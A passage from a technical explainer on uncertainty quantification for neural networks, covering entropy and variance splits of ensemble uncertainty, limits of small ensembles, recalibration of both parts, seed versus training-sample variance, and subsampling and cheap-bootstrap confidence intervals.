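One of these properties is that the measure should be largest under complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues represent ignorance by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which corresponds to a very large ensemble whose members spread evenly over that range. Total uncertainty is then 1 bit, of which 0.28 bits count as epistemic and 0.72 as noise. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half the members say 0 and the other half say 1. Someone with that ensemble knows that the outcome is fully determined, so they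 are not completely ignorant. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between members better than it measures ignorance.

The mutual information of 0.28 bits is the average amount by which learning the true probability would reduce uncertainty about the next outcome. If the true probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, learning it would reduce that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, on average. Mutual information therefore seems a reasonable guide for someone who wants better predictions, but a poor one for someone who wants to know how little the model has learned.

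Ideally, the epistemic part would also stay the same when all the members' probabilities move by the same amount, but it doesn't. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for probabilities spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is real but much smaller in this example than they report. It becomes large near 0 and 1. The epistemic part is 0.03 bits when half the members give 0.4 and half give 0.6, and 0.11 bits when half give 0 and half give 0.2.

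They also state that mutual information can fall when the members spread further apart around the same average, which should not happen to a measure of the epistemic part. This appears to be a mistake. Their example moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the property. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, including Wimmer, later proved that an entropy-based measure equivalent to mutual information for two classes always rises under such a spread. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) still repeats the claim as one of three violations.

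Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two parts together. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two maxima are equal, subtracting one from the other gives a noise estimate of zero, even if the outcomes are very noisy. They suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true noise. They acknowledge that the parts could still be added if the measures were on different scales.

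Their experiments are harder to dismiss than the thought experiments. They trained deep ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They also used a Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws variations on it from a bell curve around its weights. More data cannot reduce the true noise, but in three of the four set-ups the noise estimate started high and fell as the training data grew. When they instead shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, the noise estimate rose as it should, but the disagreement stayed very low even though accuracy collapsed.

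### Limits of small ensembles

A small ensemble cannot produce every combination of noise and disagreement. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations are impossible.

Suppose five members each predict one of two classes with complete certainty, so the noise part is zero. They can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives a disagreement part of 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. For any value in between, at least one member must be uncertain, and its entropy adds to the noise part. Christensen and colleagues show that along the boundary of the impossible region, the noise part is at most 1/*N* bits for *N* members, or 0.2 bits for five members and 0.1 for ten. They prove where the boundary lies for two classes and conjecture where it lies for more, with support from simulations.

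The limit on disagreement matters most when the members are confident. If the average probability of the less likely class is 2%, disagreement among five members is greatest when four predict 0 and one predicts 10%. The noise part is then 0.094 bits and the disagreement is 0.048 bits. If the average is 0.2%, the noise part is at least about 3.5 times the disagreement. A small disagreement between confident networks may reflect the size of the ensemble as much as what the networks have learned.

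This may help explain epistemic collapse, in which disagreement shrinks as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 million to 41 million parameters and found that the disagreement's share of the total fell to about 20% as the networks grew. Larger networks are more confident, so more of their predictions lie near the boundary. The paper describes this as only one cause of the collapse.

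They then left three classes out of training and checked how well each part flagged images from those classes. The noise part often did better than the disagreement part, although disagreement should have been the better signal for classes the networks had never seen.

Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average. Suppose half of all possible refits would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, so the true disagreement is 0.53 bits. Two members agree half the time, and the estimate is then 0, so it averages only 0.27 bits. With five members it averages 0.43 bits, almost a fifth too low. Dividing by five instead of four in the variance split causes a similar error. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects the variance exactly, but no such factor exists for entropy.

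Christensen and colleagues use an approximate correction called the jackknife. It recomputes the total with each member left out in turn, without new predictions from the networks. It then multiplies the average of these totals by *N* − 1 and subtracts the result from *N* times the original total. In their tests, the corrected disagreement stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew, but they caution that the correction can fail when there are few members or when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

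### Other ways to split

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) applies the variance split to classification by treating each class as a yes-or-no outcome. If a member gives a class probability θ, the noise variance of that outcome is θ(1 − θ). The noise part is the average of this variance over the members, and the disagreement part is the variance of θ across members. Summing over the classes gives one total for the case. The following table compares the two splits for a two-class problem, with the variances shown for one class.

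| Members' probabilities | Noise (entropy, bits) | Disagreement (entropy, bits) | Noise (variance) | Disagreement (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Half 0, half 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

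The variance split resolves the objection about shifts, since members predicting 0.4 and 0.6 now disagree exactly as much as members predicting 0 and 0.2, but it does not resolve the objection about ignorance. Members spread evenly from 0 to 1 have only a third of the maximum disagreement, and two thirds of their total uncertainty still counts as noise. This is consistent with the theorem of Sale and colleagues, which guarantees a maximum under ignorance only for total uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues nonetheless write that the label-wise split avoids all the violations.

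Small ensembles also limit the disagreement part when it is measured by variance. With five members and an average probability of 2%, the variance between members can be at most 0.0016, compared with a noise part of 0.018, so disagreement's maximum share is even smaller than under entropy.

The two measures perform almost equally well in practical tests. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on photographs of clothing and checked whether disagreement was higher for handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. The AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher value than a random familiar one, was 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, it was 0.761 and 0.760. An analyst who only needs to rank cases by uncertainty can probably use either measure.

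One clear advantage of the label-wise split is that it shows which classes the members disagree about. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) illustrates this with an ambiguous handwritten digit. The members agreed on how likely it was to be a 4, but disagreed about 2 and 6, which suggests collecting more examples of 2s and 6s.

Both splits are special cases of a more general one. A proper scoring rule is a loss for probability forecasts that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The expected value of any such loss is the sum of an irreducible entropy and a divergence between forecast and truth. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) uses this fact to let an analyst choose the loss to suit the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) extends the approach to numerical outcomes.

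This framework also explains why the variance split for trip durations misses disagreement about the noise. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) states that if the true probabilities are the only minimiser of the loss, the disagreement part is zero only when all members predict the same distribution. Squared error does not meet this condition because it depends only on the predicted mean, so members can disagree about the noise without changing the disagreement part.

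Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that the entropy split and the variance split are the same identity, applied to log loss and squared error respectively. They also prove that disagreement is unaffected by shifts only if the loss is quadratic, as squared error is. For two classes, however, a quadratic loss cannot penalize a model without limit for expecting a nearly impossible outcome, as log loss can. No single loss therefore has every property that critics have asked for.

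Sensitivity to shifts is not obviously a fault. A doctor may care much more whether a patient's risk is 0 or 20% than whether it is 40% or 60%, and mutual information is also higher in the first case.

Alamri and colleagues point out that none of these formulas refers to learning or to the amount of data, so nothing guarantees that the disagreement part would shrink with more data. They also include a third term, the distance between the averaged prediction and the truth, which cannot be computed from the ensemble's predictions alone. Any bias that the members share falls into this term.

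Another way to measure disagreement is to compare the members with each other instead of with their average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists two such measures. One has no upper limit and becomes unstable when a member gives some class a probability near zero. The other is bounded but less sensitive, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of members.

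Training many large language models is rarely affordable, so Grünefeld and colleagues approximate the label-wise split from a single model. They estimate disagreement from how much small changes to the model's weights would change its prediction. Adding this estimate to the noise part gave an AUROC of 0.63 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, whose questions have several plausible answers. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the result was close to chance. They also cite a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators become nearly useless when questions are ambiguous.

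### Recalibrating both parts

The size of the disagreement depends on choices that analysts usually make for other reasons, such as whether to use bootstrap resamples and how strongly to regularise, so there is little reason to expect it to be right. The noise part can be wrong independently, sometimes in the opposite direction.

The standard remedy for overconfident classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by one constant before they are turned into probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a constant below 1 pushes them apart. For an ensemble, the analyst usually averages the members' probabilities first and then rescales the result. Because this makes all the predictions less confident or all of them more confident, it cannot correct an ensemble that is too cautious where data are plentiful and too confident where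 they are scarce.

The method in *JUCAL* fits two constants. The first, *c*₁, is a temperature that it applies to every member separately. The second, *c*₂, stretches or shrinks the distance between each member's scores and the ensemble's average scores. If *f*ₘ stands for the scores of member *m* and *f̄* for the average, the new scores are

[(1 − *c*₂) × *f̄* + *c*₂ × *f*ₘ] / *c*₁

The method then turns these scores into probabilities and averages them over the members. It tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on validation data.

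If two members assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 to a class, setting *c*₁ to 2 changes these to 0.5 and 0.75, which makes the second member less confident. Setting *c*₂ to 2 instead moves the members apart, to 0.25 and 0.96. Where members agree, *c*₂ has no effect. A large *c*₂ with a *c*₁ below 1 can therefore raise the uncertainty in sparse regions while lowering it in dense ones.

The paper tests the method on predictions from language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, which other researchers had already adapted to six text-classification tasks. Each task had a full version and one with 10% of the training data. Fitting the constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor, while training the models took 3,800 hours of GPU time. The method reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It also reduced by up to 20% the number of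 classes a prediction had to list to include the right one with high confidence, usually 99%. On most datasets, five recalibrated models did better than fifty models with ordinary temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

The two parts also behaved more in line with theory. With fifty models, the recalibrated disagreement was much lower on the full data than on the 10% version for all six tasks. With five models, this was true for five of the six. The noise part did not fall systematically, whereas it did in the experiments of Wimmer and colleagues, which used different models and tasks.

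Log loss depends only on the averaged probabilities, so a lower loss does not prove that the split is correct. The two constants can be estimated separately only because members disagree more on some inputs than on others. Validation data come from the same source as the training data, so they provide little information about how much *c*₂ should stretch the disagreement for unfamiliar inputs. The experiments used rather large validation sets, and estimates of the two constants would be less certain with a few hundred labelled cases.

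## Finding where the disagreement comes from

Recalibration can rescale the disagreement among ensemble members, but it doesn't show why they disagree. The members may have trained on different data or started from different seeds. Averaging over more seeds reduces the variation from seeds, while reducing the variation from the training sample takes more data. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to vary both and record which sample and seed each network got.

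### Several seeds on every resample

In a nested design, the analyst draws several resamples of the training data and trains several networks on each, using a different seed for every network. Differences among networks trained on the same resample come only from training randomness. Differences between the resamples' average predictions come from the data, plus any seed noise that averaging hasn't removed.

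Suppose the commuter draws three resamples, trains two networks on each, and gets these predictions for a short ride, in minutes:

| Resample | Predictions | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12 | 11 |
| B | 13, 15 | 14 |
| C | 7, 9 | 8 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the seed variance inside each group. Both predictions lie 1 minute from their average, so the variance is (1 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 2 in every group.
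2. Find the variance of the group averages. They deviate from 11 by 0, 3 and −3, so the variance is (0 + 9 + 9)/(3 − 1) = 9.
3. Subtract the seed noise that is still in those averages. An average of two seeds has a seed variance of 2/2 = 1, so 9 − 1 = 8 is left for the training sample.

The prediction of a network trained on a new sample with a new seed would therefore have a variance of about 8 + 2 = 10, and the sample accounts for four fifths of it. Treating all six predictions as one ensemble gives 8.4, which is too low because the two networks in each pair were trained on the same sample.

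Three resamples are far too few in practice. If the group averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their true variance runs from about 2.4 to about 355. With twenty resamples, it would run from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate. The result of step 3 can be negative when the sample matters little, and analysts usually report a negative result as zero.

With a fixed number of training runs, the best number of seeds per resample for estimating the sample part is roughly one plus the ratio of seed variance to sample variance. In the bus example this is 1.25, so the minimum of two is about right. If seeds caused nine times as much variance as the sample, the best number would be ten. Each group also needs new seeds, because if all the groups reuse the same two, some of the seeds' effect is common to all the group averages and step 3 subtracts too much.

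### What averaging over seeds removes

People usually average the predictions of an ensemble, and averaging affects the two sources of variation very differently. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, split the variance of an average over *m* seeds as follows:

variance of the average = training-sample variance + seed variance / *m*

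The seed variance here is an average over possible training sets, because the seed may affect networks more with some samples than with others. The seeds affect the members independently, so their effects tend to cancel when the members are averaged. But all *m* members share one training set, so its peculiarities shift them all together.

In the bus example, averaging ten seeds leaves a variance of 8 + 2/10 = 8.2, or a standard deviation of about 2.9 minutes. The variance among those ten members is only about 2. The spread of a seeds-only ensemble therefore mostly measures variance that averaging removes, and misses the variance of 8 that averaging does not reduce. An analyst who treats the ten members as independent measurements would divide the 2 by ten and get a standard error of 0.45 minutes, less than a sixth of the real one.

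The spread can also be too large. If the sample variance were 2 and the seed variance 8, the average of ten members trained with different seeds would have a variance of 2.8, while the variance among the members would be 8.

The direct way to measure the variance of an averaged prediction is to rebuild the whole ensemble on every resample. With 50 resamples and five seeds, this takes 250 training runs. Huang and colleagues consider this too much computation and propose training one extra network instead, which cancels the seed noise of the first.

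Another way to save computing is to train one network on each resample, always with a new seed, and an ensemble on the full data whose members differ only in seed. The variance across resamples estimates the total, which is 10 in the bus example. The variance across seeds estimates the seed part, which is 2, and subtracting leaves 8 for the resampling part. With 50 resamples and five seeds, this takes 55 runs. However, it assumes that the seed variance is the same on the full data as on a resample, and five seeds give a poor estimate of that variance.

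### The case for seeds

Jain and Bates ran the nested design on four data sets and concluded that seeds cause most of the disagreement. They start from the Bayesian view, in which the data determine a probability distribution over the network's possible weights, called the posterior. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights under the posterior. Computing the posterior of a large network is impractical, so they refit the network to randomly reweighted versions of the data and apply the entropy split to the refits.

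They prove two theorems. One concerns the posterior. As the number of examples *n* grows, the mutual information approaches

½ × sum over classes of (variance of the predicted probability / the probability itself)

Both this expression and the mutual information shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. When the members disagree only slightly, a given variance in a class's probability counts for more if the class is unlikely. The formula is accurate even for an ensemble in which half the members give 0.4 and half give 0.6. The variance is 0.01 for each class, which gives 0.02 in natural units, or 0.029 bits, in agreement with the 0.03 bits from the exact calculation.

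The other theorem is that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian one approaches 1, with either ordinary resampling or Dirichlet weights.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one source. Exactly one setting of the weights must reproduce the true probabilities, and the data must be sufficient to distinguish it from the others. The fitting procedure must come very close to the best setting, both on the original data and on every reweighted version. The prior (the distribution over weights before any data arrive) must not rule out the true setting. Jain and Bates acknowledge that a correct model and unique weights are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes a network's weights but not its predictions. They add that the theorems hold only in the limit of large samples.

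The theorems are also hard to use as a justification for deep ensembles. They support the bootstrap estimator when training always comes very close to a unique best setting. In that case, two seeds on the same data would give practically the same network, so a deep ensemble would show almost no disagreement and the bootstrap estimate would come almost entirely from resampling. In the experiments, however, differences between seeds account for more of the disagreement than resampling does, so the case for deep ensembles has to rest on the experiments alone.

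The experiments divide the bootstrap estimate into two parts that add up exactly:

- The resampling part is the entropy of the average over all networks, minus the average entropy of the group averages.
- The seed part is the average entropy of the group averages, minus the average entropy of the individual networks.

Suppose two networks trained on one resample put the probability that a molecule blocks an enzyme at 0.1 and 0.5, and two trained on another put it at 0.5 and 0.9. The group averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the overall average is 0.5. The total disagreement is 0.27 bits, of which 0.12 come from resampling and 0.15 from seeds.

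For CIFAR-10, Jain and Bates trained an 18-layer image network from scratch on 50,000 small photographs. For ImageNet, they trained the same type of network on 1.28 million photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The ISIC data contain only 900 images of skin lesions, benign or malignant. They used a network already trained on other photographs to turn each of these images into 2,048 numbers, and trained only a small network from scratch on those numbers. For AG News, they adapted a pretrained language model with 14.5 million parameters to sort 120,000 news articles into four topics. The ensembles had 25 members, except for ImageNet, where they had ten.

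For each data set, they plotted one part against another over all the test cases and fitted a line. The first two columns of numbers below are the slopes. The last column, calculated from the slopes, shows how much of the whole bootstrap estimate the deep ensemble captures.

| Data set | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ whole estimate |
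|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| ISIC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The seed variance is the larger part in every row. Deep ensembles trained on the full data reproduce both its size and its ranking of the test cases well. This supports estimating the seed variance from the full data, which takes less computation, although on ISIC the estimate would be about a sixth too low.

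The exact ratios depend on choices such as the resampling scheme, which should not matter if the theorems applied at these sample sizes. With ordinary bootstrap resamples instead of Dirichlet weights, the resampling part rose from 0.11 to 0.24 of the seed part on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell slightly on ISIC, from 0.66 to 0.61. Jain and Bates attribute the generally larger values to the examples that each bootstrap resample leaves out. Dirichlet reweighting may also change flexible networks too little. The seed part was still larger than the resampling part on all three datasets.

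They also tried smaller training sets, where one would expect the sample to matter more. The resampling part was 0.21 of the seed part with 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) and 0.22 with 25%. These ratios are about twice the ratio for the full data, but the resampling part is still much smaller than the seed part. The deep ensemble tracked the seed part less well, with slopes of 1.05 and 1.26 and rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.87.

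Pretraining probably explains some of the difference between the data sets. The resampling part is largest relative to the seed part on the two data sets where the ensembles used pretrained networks. Every member of those ensembles started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the new layers, the order of the data and similar details. Nobody varied the pretraining seed, and a different pretrained network might also have changed the predictions.

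The CIFAR-10 networks may depend more on the seed because they were undertrained. They went through the data only 15 times and averaged 83% accuracy, while the ensemble of 25 reached 89%. Networks of this type usually exceed 90% individually after longer training.

Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft of the 2023 paper, also advised putting effort into training when training noise exceeds data noise. This is good advice for the first few members. With the AG News ratio, and the seed part set to 1, a single network has an uncertainty of about 1.37. Averaging five networks reduces it to 0.57, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.41. After five members, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the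 sample, and extra seeds cannot bring the total below 0.37.

### The case that ensembles fall short

Jiménez and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that measuring the two parts separately requires repeating the whole experiment, including data collection, or closely approximating this. They therefore built what they call a reference distribution, the range of predictions a model gives over new training sets and new seeds.

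In their simulation, the outcome is a known, complicated function of a single input, with little noise at low input values and a lot at high ones. They drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each, all with four hidden layers of 100 units. They compared the variance of the 200 predictions with the variance an analyst with only one data set would get from a ten-member deep ensemble or a bootstrap ensemble. The numbers below are the average variances of the predictions.

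| Training examples | Reference | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The deep ensemble captured about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 examples and less than a third with 500. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the gap to variance from the training sample, which the ensemble misses. They report that the ensemble matches the reference much better once they remove that variance from the reference.

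This can't be the full explanation, though, because they also found that seeds accounted for more of the reference variance than the sample did at almost every input. An ensemble that captured all the variance due to seeds should then have reported around half of the total or more. The ensemble members did not always train for as long as the reference networks, which may have made them more alike. The results also vary a lot from run to run. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's standard deviation over five runs was 0.011, larger than its average.

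The bootstrap ensemble's failure is more surprising because its members differ in both data and seed, so it should have the larger variance. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling cannot produce examples unlike those in the original data, and that the bootstrap is only approximate in small samples. They also trained each member on a resample containing 60% of the data, so theirs was not quite a standard bootstrap ensemble.

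They then tested the methods on real data, the durations of New York taxi trips. The training set had 1.2 million trips, so they could divide it into 100 separate parts of about 12,000 instead of resampling. They trained five networks on each part. Because these parts are nearly independent samples, this is a better test than any bootstrap, at least for networks trained on 1% of the data.

The reference variance of the logarithm of trip duration was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from seeds and 0.0033 from the sample. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, and a bootstrap ensemble gave 0.0082. The deep ensemble's variance was too low for about 80% of the test trips, but most of the difference disappeared when the reference included only the seed part.

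Averaging over only five seeds per part leaves noticeable seed noise in each average. If 0.0033 is the variance of the 100 group averages without the subtraction from the bus example, it includes roughly 0.0096/5, or 0.0019, of seed noise, and the sample accounts for only about 0.0014. Similarly, if Jain and Bates did not subtract seed noise, it accounts for roughly 0.04 of their 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 of their 0.30 on ImageNet. In both cases, subtracting it would strengthen the finding that seeds dominate.

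Similar evidence comes from classification. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling over Classifiers*, prove that an analyst with a single training set underestimates the variance and overestimates the bias by the same amount on average. To see why in the bus example, suppose the true average duration is 11 minutes and the commuter has only resample B. Its two networks differ with a variance of 2, and their average of 14 is 3 minutes too high, which looks like bias. With only resample C, the average would be 3 minutes too low. Over many possible training sets, the apparent squared bias averages 8 and the apparent variance 2, although the model's true bias is 0 and its true variance is 10.

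Gupta and colleagues also tested how well the bootstrap corrects this. They divided CIFAR-10 into 50 separate parts of 1,000 images, or 20 parts of 2,500, to measure the true variance and bias of networks trained on that many images. Bootstrap estimates were much closer to the truth than those from a single training set, but they still put the variance too low and the bias too high. The bootstrap estimated the bias better than the variance, so they suggest estimating the variance as the total error minus the bootstrap bias. They also describe a correction that resamples each resample to estimate the bootstrap's error. With 20 resamples at each level, this would require about 400 extra training runs.

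### How bias distorts both parts

Neither more seeds nor more resamples would reveal an error that all the refits share. Jiménez and colleagues show that such an error also gets into the noise estimate. When a network predicts a mean and a variance, the variance it learns is, on average,

noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

It makes no difference to the training loss whether an error comes from the outcome or from a bad prediction of the mean.

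Suppose that bus trips at 8:30 have a noise variance of 25, and that a straight line underestimates them by 4 minutes. The learned variance there is about 25 + 16 = 41. If the commuter records thousands of rides, the refitted lines become nearly identical and their disagreement falls towards 0. The split is then 41 for noise and almost nothing for epistemic uncertainty, although a better model could remove 16 of the 41. In a sense, recording more rides makes the result worse, because it removes the disagreement that might have served as a warning.

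In the simulation, the networks could not follow the complicated curve on the left side of the input range. The outcomes scattered on both sides of the smoother curve that the networks learned, so the misfit looked like noise. As the training set grew, the noise estimate improved on the right side but stayed too high on the left. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's predictions were off from the true curve by 0.147 on average, while its variance of 0.007 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.08. Across methods, bias and estimated epistemic uncertainty were largely uncorrelated, so low disagreement did not indicate low bias.

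Two common ways of stabilizing training do not solve this. One trains the mean alone before introducing the variance, and the other weights each case by a power of its predicted variance. Both may improve the mean, but any error left in it still ends up in the predicted variance.

Regularisation similarly hides uncertainty by making refits agree more closely. Suppose refits of a flexible model predict 36 minutes on average, which is the true average, with a variance of 8. A penalty that pulls every prediction halfway towards 30 minutes lowers their average to 33 and their variance to 2, but raises the expected squared error from 8 to 2 + 9 = 11. If the true average were 32 minutes, with the original refits centred on it, the same penalty would reduce the error from 8 to 2 + 1 = 3. The variance between refits is 2 in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether the penalty helped.

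The damage was milder on the taxi data. Jiménez and colleagues took the predicted variance of five networks trained on all the trips as their best estimate of the noise, about 0.122. The deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave almost exactly the same figure on average, but the two estimates differed more where the model was more biased. The benchmark also comes from networks of the same general kind, so the comparison can't detect errors that they share with the ensemble.

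### Whether seeds are enough

The two groups' measurements agree better than their conclusions do. On the taxi data, the resampling part was 0.34 of the seed part, and the deep ensemble captured 0.86 of the seed part and 0.64 of the total. These numbers fall within the ranges that Jain and Bates found on images and text, even though one group measured variances and the other entropies. Jain and Bates stress that deep ensembles capture most of the variation between refits, while Jiménez and colleagues stress that they don't capture all of it. The exception is the simulation, where the deep ensemble did much worse, probably for other reasons besides the missing sample part.

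Varying only the seed is probably enough for ranking cases, such as choosing which scans a doctor should check first, because ranking does not require the disagreement to have the right size. Deep ensembles and the seed part order the test cases almost identically, and in the simulation the seed part and the sample part were strongly correlated across inputs. Ranking can still fail for inputs on which all the members make the same mistake.

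Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This seems right for one network and an ensemble of its refits, but it does not hold in general. In their simulation with 100 examples, a Laplace approximation gave an average variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the reference. They attribute such values to a failure to learn the relation at all.

People usually report an ensemble's average prediction, and the spread among its members can be larger than the variance of that average. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, the average of five taxi networks has a variance of 0.0033 + 0.0096/5, or about 0.0052, while the variance among the deep ensemble's members was 0.0083. For an ensemble of ten, the spread is too small only if the sample part of the variance exceeds nine tenths of the seed part. The sample part was four times the seed part in the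 bus example, but it was less than nine tenths of the seed part on all four data sets of Jain and Bates. On those data sets, the spread of a deep ensemble would probably overstate the variance of its average prediction, bias aside.

How much the difference matters also depends on what the prediction is used for. A prediction interval for one taxi trip includes the noise variance of 0.122, so replacing the deep ensemble's 0.0083 with the reference value of 0.0129 would widen an interval from a single network by less than 2%. An interval for the average duration of such trips leaves the noise out and would widen by about 25%.

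## Turning the spread across refits into an interval

An interval depends on how far the estimate is likely to be from its target. The standard deviation across refits does not measure that distance directly, and the right way to convert it depends on how the analyst made the refits.

### Rescaling the spread across random splits

The mean of 100 values with a standard deviation of 10 has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1. Suppose an analyst instead estimates the standard error by drawing 100 random subsamples of 80 values each and computing the standard deviation of their means. The result will be about 0.5, half the true standard error. Some people then divide by the square root of the number of subsamples and report 0.05, which is twenty times too small. That figure measures only how precisely the analyst knows the average over all possible subsamples. Drawing 10,000 subsamples would reduce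 it to 0.005, although the data would still be the same 100 values.

To see where the 0.5 comes from, call the mean of the 80 chosen values *A* and the mean of the 20 left out *C*. The full mean is 0.8*A* + 0.2*C*, so the subsample mean misses it by 0.2 × (*A* − *C*). The two groups share no values, so the variance of *A* − *C* is 100/80 + 100/20 = 6.25. Multiplying by 0.2² gives 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. The same steps for subsamples of *m* values out of *n*, with a variance of σ², give

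variance of subsample means around the full mean = (σ²/*n*) × (*n* − *m*)/*m*

Since σ²/*n* is the square of the standard error, multiplying the spread's variance by *m*/(*n* − *m*) recovers it. In the example the factor is 80/20 = 4, and 4 × 0.25 = 1. For half-samples the factor is 1, so their spread needs no correction, and for 95% subsamples it is 19. Ordinary bootstrap resamples need no correction either. If the analyst draws only *m* values with replacement, the factor is *m*/*n*, as *Hyperparameter Selection for Subsampling Bootstraps* (2020) shows for a sample mean. (Accuracy scores from different splits need another correction, because the held-out examples change as well.)

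The factor *m*/(*n* − *m*) also works for many estimates that are not means. Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, use it for asymptotically linear estimators. In large samples, such an estimator behaves like an average of one contribution per case, with a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. Regression coefficients usually qualify. The subsample must also stay below some fixed share of the data as the data grow. Otherwise the method can fail for estimates such as the median. If you leave out one of 100 values, the median of the rest can only be the 50th or 51st of the original values in order, so the spread depends only on the gap between those two.

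The rescaling fails for estimators that are not smooth. Suppose the commuter estimates the longest possible trip by the longest recorded one. An 80% subsample contains that ride 80% of the time, so most refits give the same estimate, and all of them are too low. Subsampling can still work here under different conditions, which *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) lists in general form. They include a known scaling rate and a subsample whose share of the data approaches zero as the dataset grows. For a maximum, the error may shrink like 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. The R software described in *moonboot* (2024) takes the rate and the subsample size as inputs, and can estimate the rate from the data. For a neural network, the rate is usually unknown.

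With networks, the seed also adds to the spread, and overlap between subsamples does not shrink its contribution. In the earlier bus example, the sample variance was 8 and the seed variance 2. With 80% splits and a new seed each time, the variance across refits would be 8/4 + 2 = 4. Multiplying it by 4 gives 16, although the true variance is 10. The analyst should subtract the seed variance, multiply the remaining 2 by 4 to get 8, and add the seed variance back.

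### Percentile, normal and t intervals

There are three common ways to turn refits into a 95% interval. A percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the refitted estimates. A normal interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the (rescaled) standard deviation of the refitted estimates. A t interval uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 because a few refits give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

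Ten refits are too few to locate the outer 2.5%, because each refit is a tenth of the total. The widest possible percentile interval runs from the smallest refit to the largest. In large samples, the original estimate's error and the refits' deviations from the original estimate behave like draws from the same bell curve. The target therefore lies outside the range of ten refits as often as an eleventh draw would be the lowest or highest of eleven, which is 2 times in 11, so coverage is only about 82%. The range reaches 95% coverage at 39 refits, and analysts usually run a thousand or more.

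*A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) tested these intervals on the 60th percentile of a skewed distribution, estimated from 100 values. The table shows the coverage of these 95% intervals and of Lam's t-based method over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Refits | Percentile | Normal | Cheap bootstrap | Average width, cheap bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 92% | 2.42 |
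| 2 | 32% | 67% | 93% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 69% | 86% | 92% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 80% | 88% | 92% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 92% | 93% | 94% | 0.50 |

The percentile column agrees well with the counting argument, which predicts 33%, 67% and 82% for two, five and ten refits.

### The cheap bootstrap

The cheap bootstrap interval is

original estimate ± *t* × *S*

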